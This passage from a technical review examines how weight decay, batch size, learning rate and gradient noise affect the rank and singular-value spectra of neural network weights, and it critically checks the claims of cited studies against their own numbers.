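| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | B | η = 0.001 or 0.005 with λ = 0.006; η = 0.01 with λ = 0.0004 |
| ResNet-18, three other image sets | η | B = 16, λ = 0.0005 |
| Fully connected, ten layers of 100 units | λ | η = 0.1 |
| Fully connected, ten layers of 100 units | B | λ = 0.0005 |
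| Fully connected with residual connections, width 500 | B | λ = 0.0005 |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | B | cutoff of 0.04 instead of 0.001 |
| Small vision transformer | B | λ = 0.0005 |
| Small vision transformer | λ | η = 0.04 |

The average rank tended to fall as predicted across these sweeps. Without weight decay (λ = 0), batch size made almost no difference to the rank of ResNet-18, and the results were similar for the fully connected network and the vision transformer. The theorem covers only plain SGD, but the fully connected network showed the same pattern with a momentum of 0.9.

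Galanti and colleagues also plotted the singular values of individual layers of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 for different batch sizes. The curves crossed at roughly the same point in the spectrum. Smaller batches raised the singular values before that point and lowered those after it, which made the spectrum decay more steeply without moving the boundary between large and small values.

These experiments support the direction of the effect but leave open whether the forgetting argument explains it. Even with B = 8, η = 1.5 and λ = 0.0005, the rank bound at ε = 0.001 is about 40,000, far above the 512 output channels of ResNet-18's widest layers. The theorem also assumes a constant η, but the networks spent their last 300 epochs at a thousandth of the starting learning rate, where weight decay shrinks the weights a thousandth as much per step. Because Galanti and colleagues varied one setting at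 a time, the sweeps do not show whether rank depends on the settings only through B/(ηλ), as the bound does. Andriianov and colleagues point out that some of the benefits of weight decay come from changes in the effective learning rate, which the forgetting argument ignores.

Galanti and colleagues chose η and λ so that every ResNet-18 fitted the training images perfectly, then varied the batch size. Test accuracy rose steadily as the batches became smaller and the rank fell. A later version of the work, *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* (Galanti, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), describes the effect on test performance as "noticeable, yet marginal". Batch size affects much more than rank, so the experiment doesn't show that lower rank caused the gain.

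### Weights at a stationary point

A related argument applies once training has settled, and it doesn't require mini-batches. If the penalty is (λ/2)‖W‖² and the gradient of the total loss, including the penalty, is zero, then λW equals minus the gradient of the data loss. W is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples' δuᵀ matrices, with no remaining term from the starting weights.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, proved several consequences of this condition. In a deep linear network with a single output, each layer's vector δ has the same direction for every example, so the δuᵀ matrices sum to a rank-one matrix and every weight matrix has rank one. For nonlinear networks with K layers whose output scales as a power of the weights, they bound the ratio of the largest singular value to the Frobenius norm.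 With the logistic loss, the average of this ratio over the layers is at least λ^(1−1/K) e^(1−2/K).

If all layers are alike, a three-layer network with λ = 0.01 has a stable rank of at most about 240 in each layer. At λ = 0.0001 the limit is about 110,000, so the guarantee is useful only for strong weight decay. (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori define stable rank without squaring, so their figures are the square roots of the ones here.)

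Their experiments agree with the direction of the bound. They trained small networks with two hidden layers of 10 units on 1,000 random points, and the average ratio rose with λ even where the network misclassified many points, so a lower stable rank doesn't show that the network has learned the task. They also found stable ranks far below the matrix dimensions in six pretrained language models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. This is weak evidence about the cause, because they did not vary weight decay in that comparison and a single large singular value can make the stable rank low.

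Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, study a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one output and the squared loss. They assume that the gradient, including the weight decay term, is zero for every batch of size B. Swapping one example in a batch for another then leaves the gradient at zero, so every example must contribute the same rank-one matrix δuᵀ to the loss gradient for V, the hidden layer's weight matrix. V is a multiple of δuᵀ, so it has rank one. If the batch gradients instead have norm at most ε, V lies within 2Bε/μ of a rank-one matrix, where μ is the weight decay on V.

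One test used 1,800 examples of California house prices with eight input features, so V could have rank at most 8. The stable rank was close to 1 for μ = 0.1 and μ = 1, while V stayed almost full rank for μ between 0.0001 and 0.01. On handwritten digits, where the network predicted the digit as a number, the stable rank fell from 600 to about 1 as μ rose from 0.00001 to 1.

As with the bound of Galanti and colleagues, the numerical value of this bound is uninformative. On the housing data, the largest batch gradients had norms of just under 12, so with B = 16 and μ = 1 the theorem guarantees only that V is within about 384 of a rank-one matrix. A random matrix of the same size, with entries of variance 0.01, has a norm of about 26, so it would satisfy the bound too.

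The forgetting argument predicts where the rank collapses. Chen and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.0001, lowered it by 5% every 200 epochs, and trained for 5,000 epochs. Multiplying the decay factors over all steps shows that about 72% of the starting weights remained at a weight decay of μ = 0.01, but only about 4% at μ = 0.1. The rank collapsed between these two values. However, the stable rank depended only weakly on the batch size, unlike in the sweeps on image classifiers.

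Other sweeps also show that weight decay must be strong enough to have an effect. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) trained fully connected networks on regression with λ set to 0.001, 0.0001, 0.00001 or 0. Only λ = 0.001 aligned the layers' weights with their input features and gave the weights a low-rank bias. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that more weight decay lowers the rank further, until the weights collapse to zero.

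### Weight decay on a product of matrices

Weight decay can also favour low rank directly, again without mini-batches, when a network multiplies two weight matrices. Suppose a mode of the product W = ABᵀ has singular value σ = ab, where a and b are its strengths in the two factors. The penalty (λ/2)(a² + b²) is smallest when a = b = √σ, where it equals λσ. Adding up the modes gives λ times the nuclear norm of W. This penalty pushes every singular value down with the same force, however small the value is, and can take it to zero. A squared penalty on W itself pushes with a force proportional to σ, which fades as σ shrinks. Getting the constant force on a single matrix requires penalising its nuclear norm explicitly, as Andriianov and colleagues do.

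*Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) proves that each local minimum of the loss with weight decay on both factors is a local minimum of the loss with a nuclear norm penalty, subject to the maximum rank that the factors allow. Under gradient flow, the two losses converge to each other exponentially fast if the weights stay bounded, so the pressure toward low rank starts long before training ends. The proof holds for any data and requires only that the loss be differentiable.

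With squared loss and whitened inputs, the result is easy to compute. A target singular value s becomes s/(1 + λ) if the model is a single matrix, and the larger of s − λ and 0 if it is a product of two. For λ = 0.5 and a target with five modes:

| Target singular values | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Product of two matrices | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
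| Each of the two factors | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |

The single matrix keeps rank 5 and the shape of its spectrum. The product and each of its factors drop to rank 3, but the factors have flatter spectra. Kobayashi and colleagues trained two 5 × 5 matrices on this target with various values of λ. As λ grew, the singular values of the product fell linearly and reached zero one by one.

### One-way jumps in deeper linear networks

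With L factors, the penalty λ(‖W_1‖² + ... + ‖W_L‖²) is equivalent to a penalty of λL Σ σ_i^(2/L) on their product, where σ_i are the product's singular values. For L > 2, this is closer than the nuclear norm to counting nonzero singular values, but the loss can then have several local minima of different ranks, and gradient descent may get stuck in one whose rank is too high.

Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, proved that for matrix completion with small enough weight decay λ and learning rate η, SGD that has come close to a solution of rank r never returns to a higher rank. From any starting point, it eventually reaches rank r or lower, for every r ≥ 1.

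Once a mode becomes weak enough, weight decay can keep it from recovering. The strength a of a mode in each layer follows da/dt = a^(L−1)(σ* − a^L) − 2λa. For L = 3 and small a, the data term is about a²σ* and the decay term is 2λa, so decay wins once a falls below roughly 2λ/σ*. With σ* = 1 and λ = 0.1, any mode whose singular value in the product is below about 0.008 shrinks to zero. Mini-batch noise cannot restore it, because the noise is also multiplied by a². For L = 2, both terms are proportional to a, and a mode with σ* > 2λ always grows back.

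The rank can fall when SGD, by chance, draws its examples from the same r columns of the matrix for many steps in a row. The weights for the other columns then receive no gradient, so weight decay shrinks them toward zero. For a d × d matrix, the probability of T such draws in a row is at least (r/d)^T, where T is of order 1/(ηλ).

Wang and Jacot demonstrated the jumps on a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (1, x) and (0.25, 1), where x is the missing entry and only x = 4 gives rank one. They trained a three-layer network with λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2 after a gentler start. At various times they copied the network and trained the copy with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02 to fit the data closely. The second singular value collapsed around step 2,000. Copies made before the jump found a rank-two solution, and copies made after it recovered the missing entry. For λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, (1/2)^(1/(ηλ)) is about 10⁻¹⁵, so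 the theorem's estimate of the chance of a jump is far too low.

SGD jumped to the rank-one completion even though its penalty is higher. Among completions that fit the observed entries exactly, the rank-two one with x = 0.25 has Σ σ_i^(2/3) ≈ 1.99, while the rank-one completion has 2.62. SGD ended at rank one because it could not return to rank two.

Deeper networks were more likely to jump. On a harder version of the problem, with 0.1 in place of 0.25, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, while none of the five three-layer networks did. When Wang and Jacot alternated between large and small values of η and λ, jumps happened only during the periods with large values.

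This result is hard to apply to ordinary training for two reasons. The theorem assumes that SGD draws examples independently, but most people shuffle the data and use each example once per epoch, which limits how long a lucky run of draws can last. Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the average wait for a jump can be extremely long. Given unlimited time, the same process would push the network down to rank one or lower even if the data require a higher rank, so a low-rank solution that fits well would be only temporary.

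### Attention layers in language models

Each attention head contains two products of weight matrices, one of the query and key matrices and one of the value and output matrices. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the pseudo-rank of these products, which is the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. They trained 125-million-parameter language models with AdamW and varied the weight decay only in the attention layers. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo-rank of both products, and a common setting of 0.1 lowered it noticeably compared with no decay. A vision transformer gave similar results.

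Weight decay in the attention layers had a small and not always favourable effect on perplexity, measured on held-out text, where lower is better. With weight decay of 0.25 in the other layers, perplexity was 11.63 without decay in the attention layers, 11.52 with 0.1 and 11.58 with 0.25. Raising the decay in the other layers from 0 to 0.25 had a larger effect, lowering perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52 with 0.1 in the attention layers.

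Kobayashi and colleagues also checked whether Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, meets the condition under which weight decay acts as a nuclear norm penalty. The condition is that the two factors of each product have matching row norms, and they mostly did. This is consistent with a pressure toward low rank during training, but it does not show how much weight decay lowered the model's rank.

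In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), Han, Bordt and colleagues repeated the measurement on larger models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo-2-style model on 30 billion tokens (word pieces), with weight decay from 0 to 1. More decay again lowered the rank, but at the default of 0.1 the attention products were still nearly full rank. At 1.0, the pseudo-rank of the query–key product had roughly halved, while that of the value–output product had barely changed. In Llama-2-style models, the value–output rank stayed stable up to a decay of 1.0 and collapsed at higher values, along with performance.

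Short training may explain part of the gap between the two studies. With 512 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, the OLMo-2 run took about 14,300 steps. AdamW's weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, and the learning rate η fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004 along a cosine curve. Roughly 73% of the starting weights would survive the run at λ = 0.1, against about 4% at λ = 1. The collapse in the housing experiment happened between similar fractions. These fractions do not explain why the query–key product responded so much more than the value–output product, since both decayed at the same rate.

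Han and colleagues suggest that the lower rank of the query–key product may help a model learn new tasks. After this amount of pretraining, the models with a weight decay of 1.0 did best after fine-tuning on reasoning problems. But stronger decay also reduced overfitting and made information in the models' internal representations easier to read out with a linear classifier. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the effect of rank from these other changes.

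## Does the learning rate change the spectrum when there is no gradient noise?

When every step uses the whole training set, the gradient has no noise, and the learning rate can affect the result only through step length. Very short steps follow gradient flow, so halving η doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same point. Two runs with small learning rates, stopped at the same loss, should therefore produce the same spectrum.

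Different learning rates can produce quite different spectra when training stops after the same number of steps. In the two-layer example of the mode equation, with targets of 1 and 0.1, the effective rank of the product after 1,000 steps is 1.04 at η = 0.01 and 1.36, its final value, at η = 0.05. The slower run reaches the same spectrum after 5,000 steps, so the larger learning rate did not raise the final rank. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a review of methods for recovering signals from few measurements, likewise describes early stopping as giving a low-rank approximation of the target, with a rank that depends on the stopping time.

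Ordinary networks follow the same rule while η is small. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026) found in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* that the number of steps needed to reach a fixed training loss fell roughly in proportion to 1/η. A fair test of the learning rate therefore has to compare runs at equal training loss.

### Sharpness and the 2/η limit

The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller the learning rate must be for gradient descent to converge. For a single weight w with loss ½sw², the gradient is sw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηs, and w converges to zero only if η < 2/s. If s = 10 and η = 0.15, the factor is −0.5, and w jumps back and forth across zero while shrinking. At η = 0.25 the factor is −1.5, and |w| grows without bound.

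In a network, the sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss) takes the place of s. Apart from exceptional starting points, gradient descent can settle only where the sharpness is at most 2/η. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues trained standard networks with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness usually rises during training until it reaches about 2/η. It then stays near that value while the loss keeps falling on average, though not at every step. They named this regime the edge of stability.

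### What the limit excludes

The smallest model with two layers fits a product uv to a target y, with loss ½(uv − y)². The second derivative is v² with respect to u and u² with respect to v, and the mixed derivative is 2uv − y. At a minimum uv = y, so the mixed derivative is uv and the Hessian has rows (v², uv) and (uv, u²). Its eigenvalues are 0 and u² + v². Gradient descent can therefore settle only on solutions with u² + v² ≤ 2/η. For y = 1:

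| u | v | Sharpness | Largest η that can settle there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.02 |

The product is 1 in every row, so a large η restricts only how the two layers share the work.

Gradient flow cannot make such a choice because it keeps u² − v² constant, but large steps break this conservation. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity*, 2021) studied the same problem with vectors u and v whose inner product should equal y. They proved that gradient descent still converges from almost every starting point at learning rates up to nearly twice the usual stability limit, and ends with ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² ≤ 2/η. In one run with y = 1 and η = 0.0122, the vectors started with lengths 18 and 0.09. The distance between them fell from 18.0 to 0.015, far below the theorem's upper bound of 12.7.

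In a matrix factorisation whose target is fully observed, the same reasoning applies to each mode. A balanced mode with target σ* has a sharpness of 2σ*, so weak modes are the last to become unstable as η grows, and the stability limit does not remove them. A large η can still change the spectra of the separate layers. For example, suppose two layers fit modes with targets 1 and 0.1, splitting the weak mode evenly but the strong one as 5 and 0.2. Their singular values are then (5, 0.32) and (0.32, 0.2), with stable ranks of 1.0 and 1.4. This solution is unstable at learning rates above 0.08. If the layers become balanced, both have singular values (1, 0.32) and a stable rank of 1.1, while their product is unchanged.

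Balancing also depends on the loss function. *Good regularity creates large learning rate implicit biases* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared two functions of u and v that have their minima along the curve uv = 1, one of which rises much more steeply away from the curve. Starting near (0.2, 10), large steps balanced the weights on the gentler function but not on the steeper one. The choice of loss and activation function made a similar difference in neural networks.

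### Deeper linear networks past the limit

If η is too large even for the flattest solution, gradient descent does not necessarily diverge. Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues proved in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2025) that for L layers the balanced solution is the flattest, with a sharpness of Lσ*₁^(2−2/L), where σ*₁ is the largest target singular value. For σ*₁ = 10, the sharpness is 20 with two layers, about 65 with three and about 126 with four, so the corresponding limits on η are 0.1, 0.031 and 0.016.

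When the learning rate is slightly past the limit, the top mode alternates between a value below its target and one above it, which can be up to twice the target. The weaker modes stay at their targets. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with a three-layer network and a 50 × 50 target with singular values 10, 9.5 and 9. Their formula puts the onset of oscillation at η = 0.031 for the first mode, 0.033 for the second and 0.036 for the third, and the singular values matched these predictions. The spectrum measured in this regime therefore depends on the training step, and only the strongest modes change between steps.

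The proof assumes that the singular directions are already aligned with the target. Ghosh and colleagues also expect ordinary networks to behave differently, because their loss often has directions of negative curvature along which training can escape an oscillation.

### Full-batch sweeps on ordinary networks

Matveev and colleagues measured how the final weights of ordinary networks depend on η. Their basic network had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU units, and they trained it on the first 5,000 images of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. For each setting, they first computed the gradient-flow path and recorded s_GF, the largest sharpness along it. They then trained from the same starting weights to the same loss with at least 20 learning rates, from a quarter of 2/s_GF up to the point of divergence.

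The results changed abruptly near the critical rate η_c = 2/s_GF. Below η_c, the final sharpness and the norm of the weights barely depended on η. Above it, the sharpness fell along the curve 2/η, while the norm rose. The norm followed this pattern whether it was measured as the ℓ1 norm, the ℓ2 norm or the sum of the layers' nuclear norms. Convolutional networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer gave similar results. Training to a lower loss usually lowered η_c, because gradient flow reached sharper regions on the way.

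There were exceptions. In networks two to ten times as wide, trained on MNIST, the norm fell as η rose past η_c, then stayed nearly constant. With starting weights ten times larger than usual, the norm was very high and fell as η rose. With the cross-entropy loss, the sharpness dropped again late in training and ended below 2/η.

Even below η_c, gradient descent ended a considerable distance from the gradient-flow solution, though the two solutions had nearly the same norm and sharpness. Matveev and colleagues did not compare the spectra, so their results do not show whether the singular values also differ.

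The rise in norm above η_c is weak evidence about rank, because scaling up a whole matrix raises its norm without changing any of the rank measures. If a layer's nuclear norm grew faster than its Frobenius norm, that would suggest a flatter spectrum, but Matveev and colleagues report only that the norms behaved alike, and they summed the norms over all layers.

A simple model that they analysed shows why norm and rank can part ways. It predicts w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂ from two inputs, and the squares w₁² and w₂² are the singular values of its product matrix. With one training example, which has inputs (1, 2) and target 2, every perfect fit satisfies w₁² + 2w₂² = 2, the same condition as in the earlier example of commuting measurements. The sharpness at a fit is 4w₁² + 16w₂². The smallest-sum fit that gradient flow approaches from small weights, (w₁², w₂²) = (0, 1), therefore has the largest sharpness,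 16. If a larger η stops gradient descent at the 2/η limit, as happened in most of their runs at the edge of stability, the solution moves as follows:

| η | Sharpness limit | w₁², w₂² | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.125 | 16 or more | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.167 | 12 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| almost 0.25 | 8 | 2, 0 | 2 | 1 |

The norm rises throughout, while the rank rises and then falls. The last row is an idealised end point, since gradient descent often diverges before reaching it.

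The smallest-norm networks never had the lowest test error. On MNIST with squared error, test error was lowest at an intermediate η. On CIFAR-10, the same pattern was weaker with cross-entropy and absent with squared error. The singular values of these networks are unknown, so the sweeps do not show whether lower test error is related to rank.

### Flat minima and the nuclear norm

Other work suggests that flat solutions should have a low nuclear norm, which seems to contradict the rising norms in these sweeps. In *Flat minima generalize for low-rank matrix recovery*, Ding, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2022) studied a product X = LRᵀ fitted to linear measurements of an unknown low-rank matrix. They measured flatness by the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues), rescaled when the matrix is not square. If the measurements reveal the whole matrix, this trace is 2(‖L‖² + ‖R‖²) at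 a perfect fit. Weight decay penalises ‖L‖² + ‖R‖², whose smallest value for a given X is twice the nuclear norm of X. The flattest factors are then also the balanced ones and the ones with the smallest norm.

With partial measurements, the flattest solutions differ from the smallest-norm solutions. The flattest ones minimise the nuclear norm of D₁XD₂, where the matrices D₁ and D₂ depend on the measurements. In matrix completion, D₁ and D₂ are diagonal and give more weight to rows and columns with more observed entries. Similarly, the sharpness of the model with inputs (1, 2) is a weighted sum of w₁² and w₂², with four times as much weight on w₂². If the two inputs were equal, the flattest fits would also be the smallest-norm fits.

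For random Gaussian measurements, the weighting is nearly even. Ding and colleagues proved that every flattest solution then recovers the unknown matrix exactly, provided the number of measurements is at least a constant times the rank times the larger dimension of the matrix. For matrix completion, they proved only approximate recovery, and their proof requires more observed entries than nuclear norm minimisation does, but their experiments suggested that recovery is exact.

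Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, extended the link to any depth L ≥ 2. They assumed the restricted isometry property, under which the measurements preserve the size of every low-rank matrix up to a small relative error δ. For a product M with d₀ columns and d_L rows, the smallest possible trace is then

L (d₀d_L)^(1/L) ‖M‖_*^(2−2/L),

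up to a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ, where ‖M‖_* is the nuclear norm. The flattest fit therefore has a nuclear norm at most (1 + δ)/(1 − δ) times the smallest possible one, or 1.22 times for δ = 0.1. Matrix completion breaks the assumption, since a matrix whose only nonzero entry is unobserved produces measurements of zero.

Neither theorem concerns the learning rate directly. Both describe the flattest solutions without showing that training finds them, and both measure flatness by the trace of the Hessian, whereas η limits only its largest eigenvalue. For a fully observed target and two balanced layers, that eigenvalue is 2σ₁, while the trace depends on all the singular values. A limit on sharpness therefore constrains the largest singular value but has little effect on the others. Some kinds of gradient noise favour a small trace, but full-batch training has no gradient noise.

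A flat solution can also have a high rank. In Razin and Cohen's example, the matrix has rows (x, 1) and (1, 0), and x is the missing entry. D₁ and D₂ weight the second row and column by √2, so the weighted nuclear norm is proportional to √(x² + 8). The flattest completion is therefore x = 0, which has the highest effective rank, whereas gradient flow can drive x toward infinity. In this problem, a preference for flat solutions would oppose the low-rank bias.

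### A direct test in matrix completion

Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025), in *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, varied the learning rate in matrix completion and examined the spectrum. The true matrix was 100 × 100 with rank 3, and they supplied 900 of its entries. They modelled it as UUᵀ, with U also 100 × 100 and initialized at a Frobenius norm of 0.01, and ran 10⁶ steps of full-batch gradient descent at each of several learning rates.

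Smaller learning rates converged more slowly, but η had no clear relation to how quickly the final singular values decayed. All the final weight matrices were only approximately low-rank. When Hou and colleagues fixed η at 0.01 and changed the starting norm, starting closer to zero made the singular values decay faster. Both results agree with the gradient-flow account, in which the spectrum depends on the starting norm but not on η.

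This is good evidence against a strong effect of η on the product, but the test covers a limited range of learning rates. For this loss, if every entry were observed, the sharpness at the true matrix would be four times the largest singular value, which is typically about 125. Only 900 entries (9% of the total) are observed, so the sharpness there is at least about 45. Gradient descent could not settle there at a rate above roughly 0.04, about four times the reference rate of 0.01. The test also can't show the main effect of large steps in a two-layer factorisation, which is to balance the factors, because the model uses the same matrix U for both and they are balanced from the start.

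### Heavy tails without noise

In nonlinear networks, a few very large steps can reshape a layer's whole spectrum. In *From Spikes to Heavy Tails*, Kothapalli, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained the first layer of a two-layer network with 1,000 inputs and 1,500 hidden tanh units, using all 2,000 training examples at every step. The inputs were random, and the target depended on a single direction of the input, with some added noise.

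After one step of gradient descent at η = 0.1, the spectrum of the first layer still looked random. At η = 2,000, one singular value was a clear outlier, and the test loss fell. These rates are not comparable with those for ordinary networks, because this network divides its signals by the square roots of its layer sizes, which makes the gradients tiny. Full-batch Adam, whose first step depends only on the signs of the gradients, produced an outlier at η = 1.

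Further large steps also changed the bulk. With Adam at η = 0.2, an outlier appeared after one step, the bulk had begun to decay by step 5, and a heavy tail was forming by step 50. Gradient descent at η = 2,000 produced a heavy tail within 10 steps. These runs had no gradient noise, so heavy tails cannot require it.

Lowering the learning rate delayed the heavy tail more than proportionally. Adam produced a heavy tail after 10 steps at η = 1. If only the product of η and the number of steps mattered, it would have needed about 100 steps at η = 0.1, but Kothapalli and colleagues report that it took up to 10,000, and about a million at η = 0.01. They attribute the difference to the gap between the first outlier and the bulk, but they have no theory of how that gap determines the speed.

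In very wide networks, theory predicts outliers above an unchanged bulk. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) derives when these outliers emerge, accounting for how the learned change depends on the random starting weights. The theory assumes that the width grows while the batch size and the number of steps stay fixed, so the updates span only a few directions. It described ResNets with widths from 256 to 2,048 well when they were trained on CIFAR-10. In the experiment of Kothapalli and colleagues, the batch was larger than either dimension of the weight matrix, so the updates could affect every direction. Lauditi and colleagues also found that training reshaped the whole bulk in tasks with many outputs, such as ImageNet classification and language modelling, so a few outliers above an unchanged bulk do not describe those networks well.

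A heavy-tailed spectrum is not necessarily closer to low rank than a bulk with one outlier, because the stable rank can rise when several large singular values replace a single dominant one. Kothapalli and colleagues measured how heavy the tail was but did not compute any of the rank measures. For Adam learning rates between 0.01 and 1, heavier tails after 10 steps went with lower test loss, but at larger rates the test loss got worse. They also trained two standard image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, with full-batch Adam at η = 0.01, and heavy tails appeared in some layers after 10 steps.

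## What does gradient noise, scaled by the learning rate, do to the singular values?

Mini-batches add random noise to the gradient at every training step, and the learning rate sets the strength of that noise. The full-batch experiments showed that heavy-tailed spectra can appear without gradient noise, but the noise can still change the singular values.

### Why the noise depends on η/B

Averaging over B independent examples divides the variance of the gradient by B. If one example's gradient has variance v for some weight, the noise in a step of size η moves that weight by a random amount with variance η²v/B. One unit of gradient-flow time takes 1/η steps, and the variances of the steps add up, so the random movement per unit of time has variance ηv/B. Doubling both η and B leaves this variance unchanged.

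When ηs is small, the ratio η/B also sets how much a weight fluctuates once training has settled. For a single weight w with loss ½sw², the variance of w settles at ηv/(Bs(2 − ηs)). For small ηs this is about ηv/(2Bs), which depends on η and B only through their ratio. The true variance is twice this approximation at ηs = 1, and it grows without limit as ηs approaches the stability limit of 2.

### Noise pushes singular values apart

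Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, applied this scaling to a whole spectrum. They followed the squared singular values x_i = σ_i², which are the eigenvalues of WᵀW. Dyson Brownian motion, a model from 1962, describes how the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix move when its entries change at random. For SGD it gives

x_i ← x_i + ηK_i + (η²/B) Σ_{j≠i} g_i²/(x_i − x_j) + (η/√B) √2 g_i ξ_i,

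where K_i is the pull of the loss on x_i, g_i is the noise strength for one example and ξ_i is a standard Gaussian random number. The sum is a repulsion, which pushes x_i away from its neighbours and grows as they get closer.

A 2 × 2 example shows where the repulsion comes from. If a symmetric matrix has two eigenvalues equal to κ, and noise changes its diagonal entries to κ + a and κ − a and its off-diagonal entries to c, the eigenvalues become κ ± √(a² + c²). They stay equal only if a and c are both zero, so random noise almost always separates them.

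Aarts and colleagues then derived the distribution of the eigenvalues after long training, assuming that the pull on each eigenvalue depends only on that eigenvalue. The learning rate and batch size affect this distribution only through their ratio, η/B. A larger ratio spreads each eigenvalue more widely around the value that minimises the loss.

They tested this on a Gaussian restricted Boltzmann machine, a small generative model with a single weight matrix. The target had ten modes, eight of which formed four equal pairs. They trained 7,500 models for each setting of the learning rate η and batch size B, with η between 0.01 and 0.1 and B between 4 and 64. The models never learned the pairs as exactly equal, and the average gap within a pair grew in proportion to √(η/B).

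A second test used a linear model that learns to copy a 2 × 2 matrix. Mini-batch noise faded as the copy improved, so Aarts and colleagues added noise of constant strength A by hand. If the two target eigenvalues differ by d, the average learned gap is

½(d + √(d² + 4πAη/B)).

With A = 1 and η/B = 0.01, two equal eigenvalues end up about 0.18 apart, but two that differ by 1 end up only 1.03 apart. Repulsion this strong changes the spacing of singular values that are close together but hardly moves an outlier.

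There is less evidence from language models. Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, trained a transformer with about 210,000 parameters using AdamW and tracked its 64 × 16 key matrices. By the end of training, 15–25% of the spectrum lay in a tail outside the Marchenko–Pastur bulk, and the bulk had widened. The gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues matched the random-matrix prediction, but they had also matched it before training, so the match is little evidence of what SGD noise does. They did not test the η/B rule on this model, because AdamW adapts its step sizes.

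### An equation for each singular value

*From SGD to Spectra* gives an equation for the singular values themselves. It assumes isotropic noise, meaning that every weight receives independent noise of the same strength, whatever the current weights are. For a matrix with n rows and m ≤ n columns, the equation is

dσ_k = −η u_kᵀ∇ℒ(W)v_k dt + ηD [(n − m + 1)/(2σ_k) + Σ_{j≠k} σ_k/(σ_k² − σ_j²)] dt + √(2ηD) dβ_k,

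where t counts training steps and D is the strength of the noise. Its terms are:

- −η u_kᵀ∇ℒ(W)v_k, the effect of the gradient. The singular value grows if growth along its own direction lowers the loss.
- (n − m + 1)/(2σ_k), a push away from zero. It is strongest for small singular values and for matrices far from square.
- The sum over j, which is the repulsion between singular values.
- √(2ηD) dβ_k, a random kick of the same average size for every singular value.

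The two terms in square brackets have the wrong constants. A matrix with one column has a single singular value, the length of that column, so for a random walk in n dimensions the bracket should be (n − 1)/σ. The formula gives n/(2σ). The error does not affect how the terms scale with η.

Isotropic noise works against low rank. Without a gradient, it adds an independent random matrix to W. If W is a 512 × 512 matrix of rank one with a singular value of 10, and the accumulated noise has the size of a Glorot initialisation, the threshold rank at 5% rises from 1 to about 350.

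To find where the spectrum settles, *From SGD to Spectra* drops the repulsion and replaces the gradient with a steady pull of strength β₁ on each squared singular value. The resulting density is

p(σ) ∝ σ^((n−m+1)/2) exp(−β₁σ²/(4ηD)).

In this formula, the learning rate only sets the scale of the singular values. If η quadruples while β₁ and D stay fixed, the whole distribution stretches by a factor of two, which leaves the stable and effective ranks unchanged. If D and β₁ also depend on η, the stretching factor changes but is still the same for all singular values. The theory therefore predicts that the learning rate does not affect these ranks once the spectrum has settled.

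The exponential factor makes the tail of this density fall off as sharply as a Gaussian, although the paper describes it as a power law. For a square matrix, in units where β₁/(4ηD) = 1, the density falls by a factor of about 115,000 between σ = 2 and σ = 4, whereas a power law with exponent 3 would fall by a factor of 8.

The density also fits rectangular layers poorly. For a 1,024 × 256 matrix, it implies singular values that differ by only about 4%, whereas in an untrained random matrix of that shape the largest is about three times the smallest. The density is too narrow because the derivation left out the repulsion between singular values, which spreads them apart.

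In the paper's own comparison, the fitted density had roughly the right shape in the tail but substantially underestimated the number of singular values there. The method did better at predicting the eight largest singular values of a layer in a fully connected network over 800 training batches. Its predictions stayed close to the true values until about batch 300. Because they used the gradient at every step, the agreement is weak evidence for the noise terms.

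The paper attributes the mismatches to anisotropic noise, citing as evidence a correlation between the repulsion term and the rest of the measured change. But the equation implies such a correlation even for isotropic noise, because the measured change in a singular value includes the repulsion.

### The vision-transformer sweep

The same paper reports a learning-rate sweep on a small vision transformer with two encoder layers. As η rose from 0.001 to 0.1, the gap between the largest and the median singular value grew in every layer. The slope of the fitted trend ranged from about 0.16 for the output layer to about 0.81 for the second feed-forward matrix of one encoder layer. Beyond a critical learning rate, the gap shrank.

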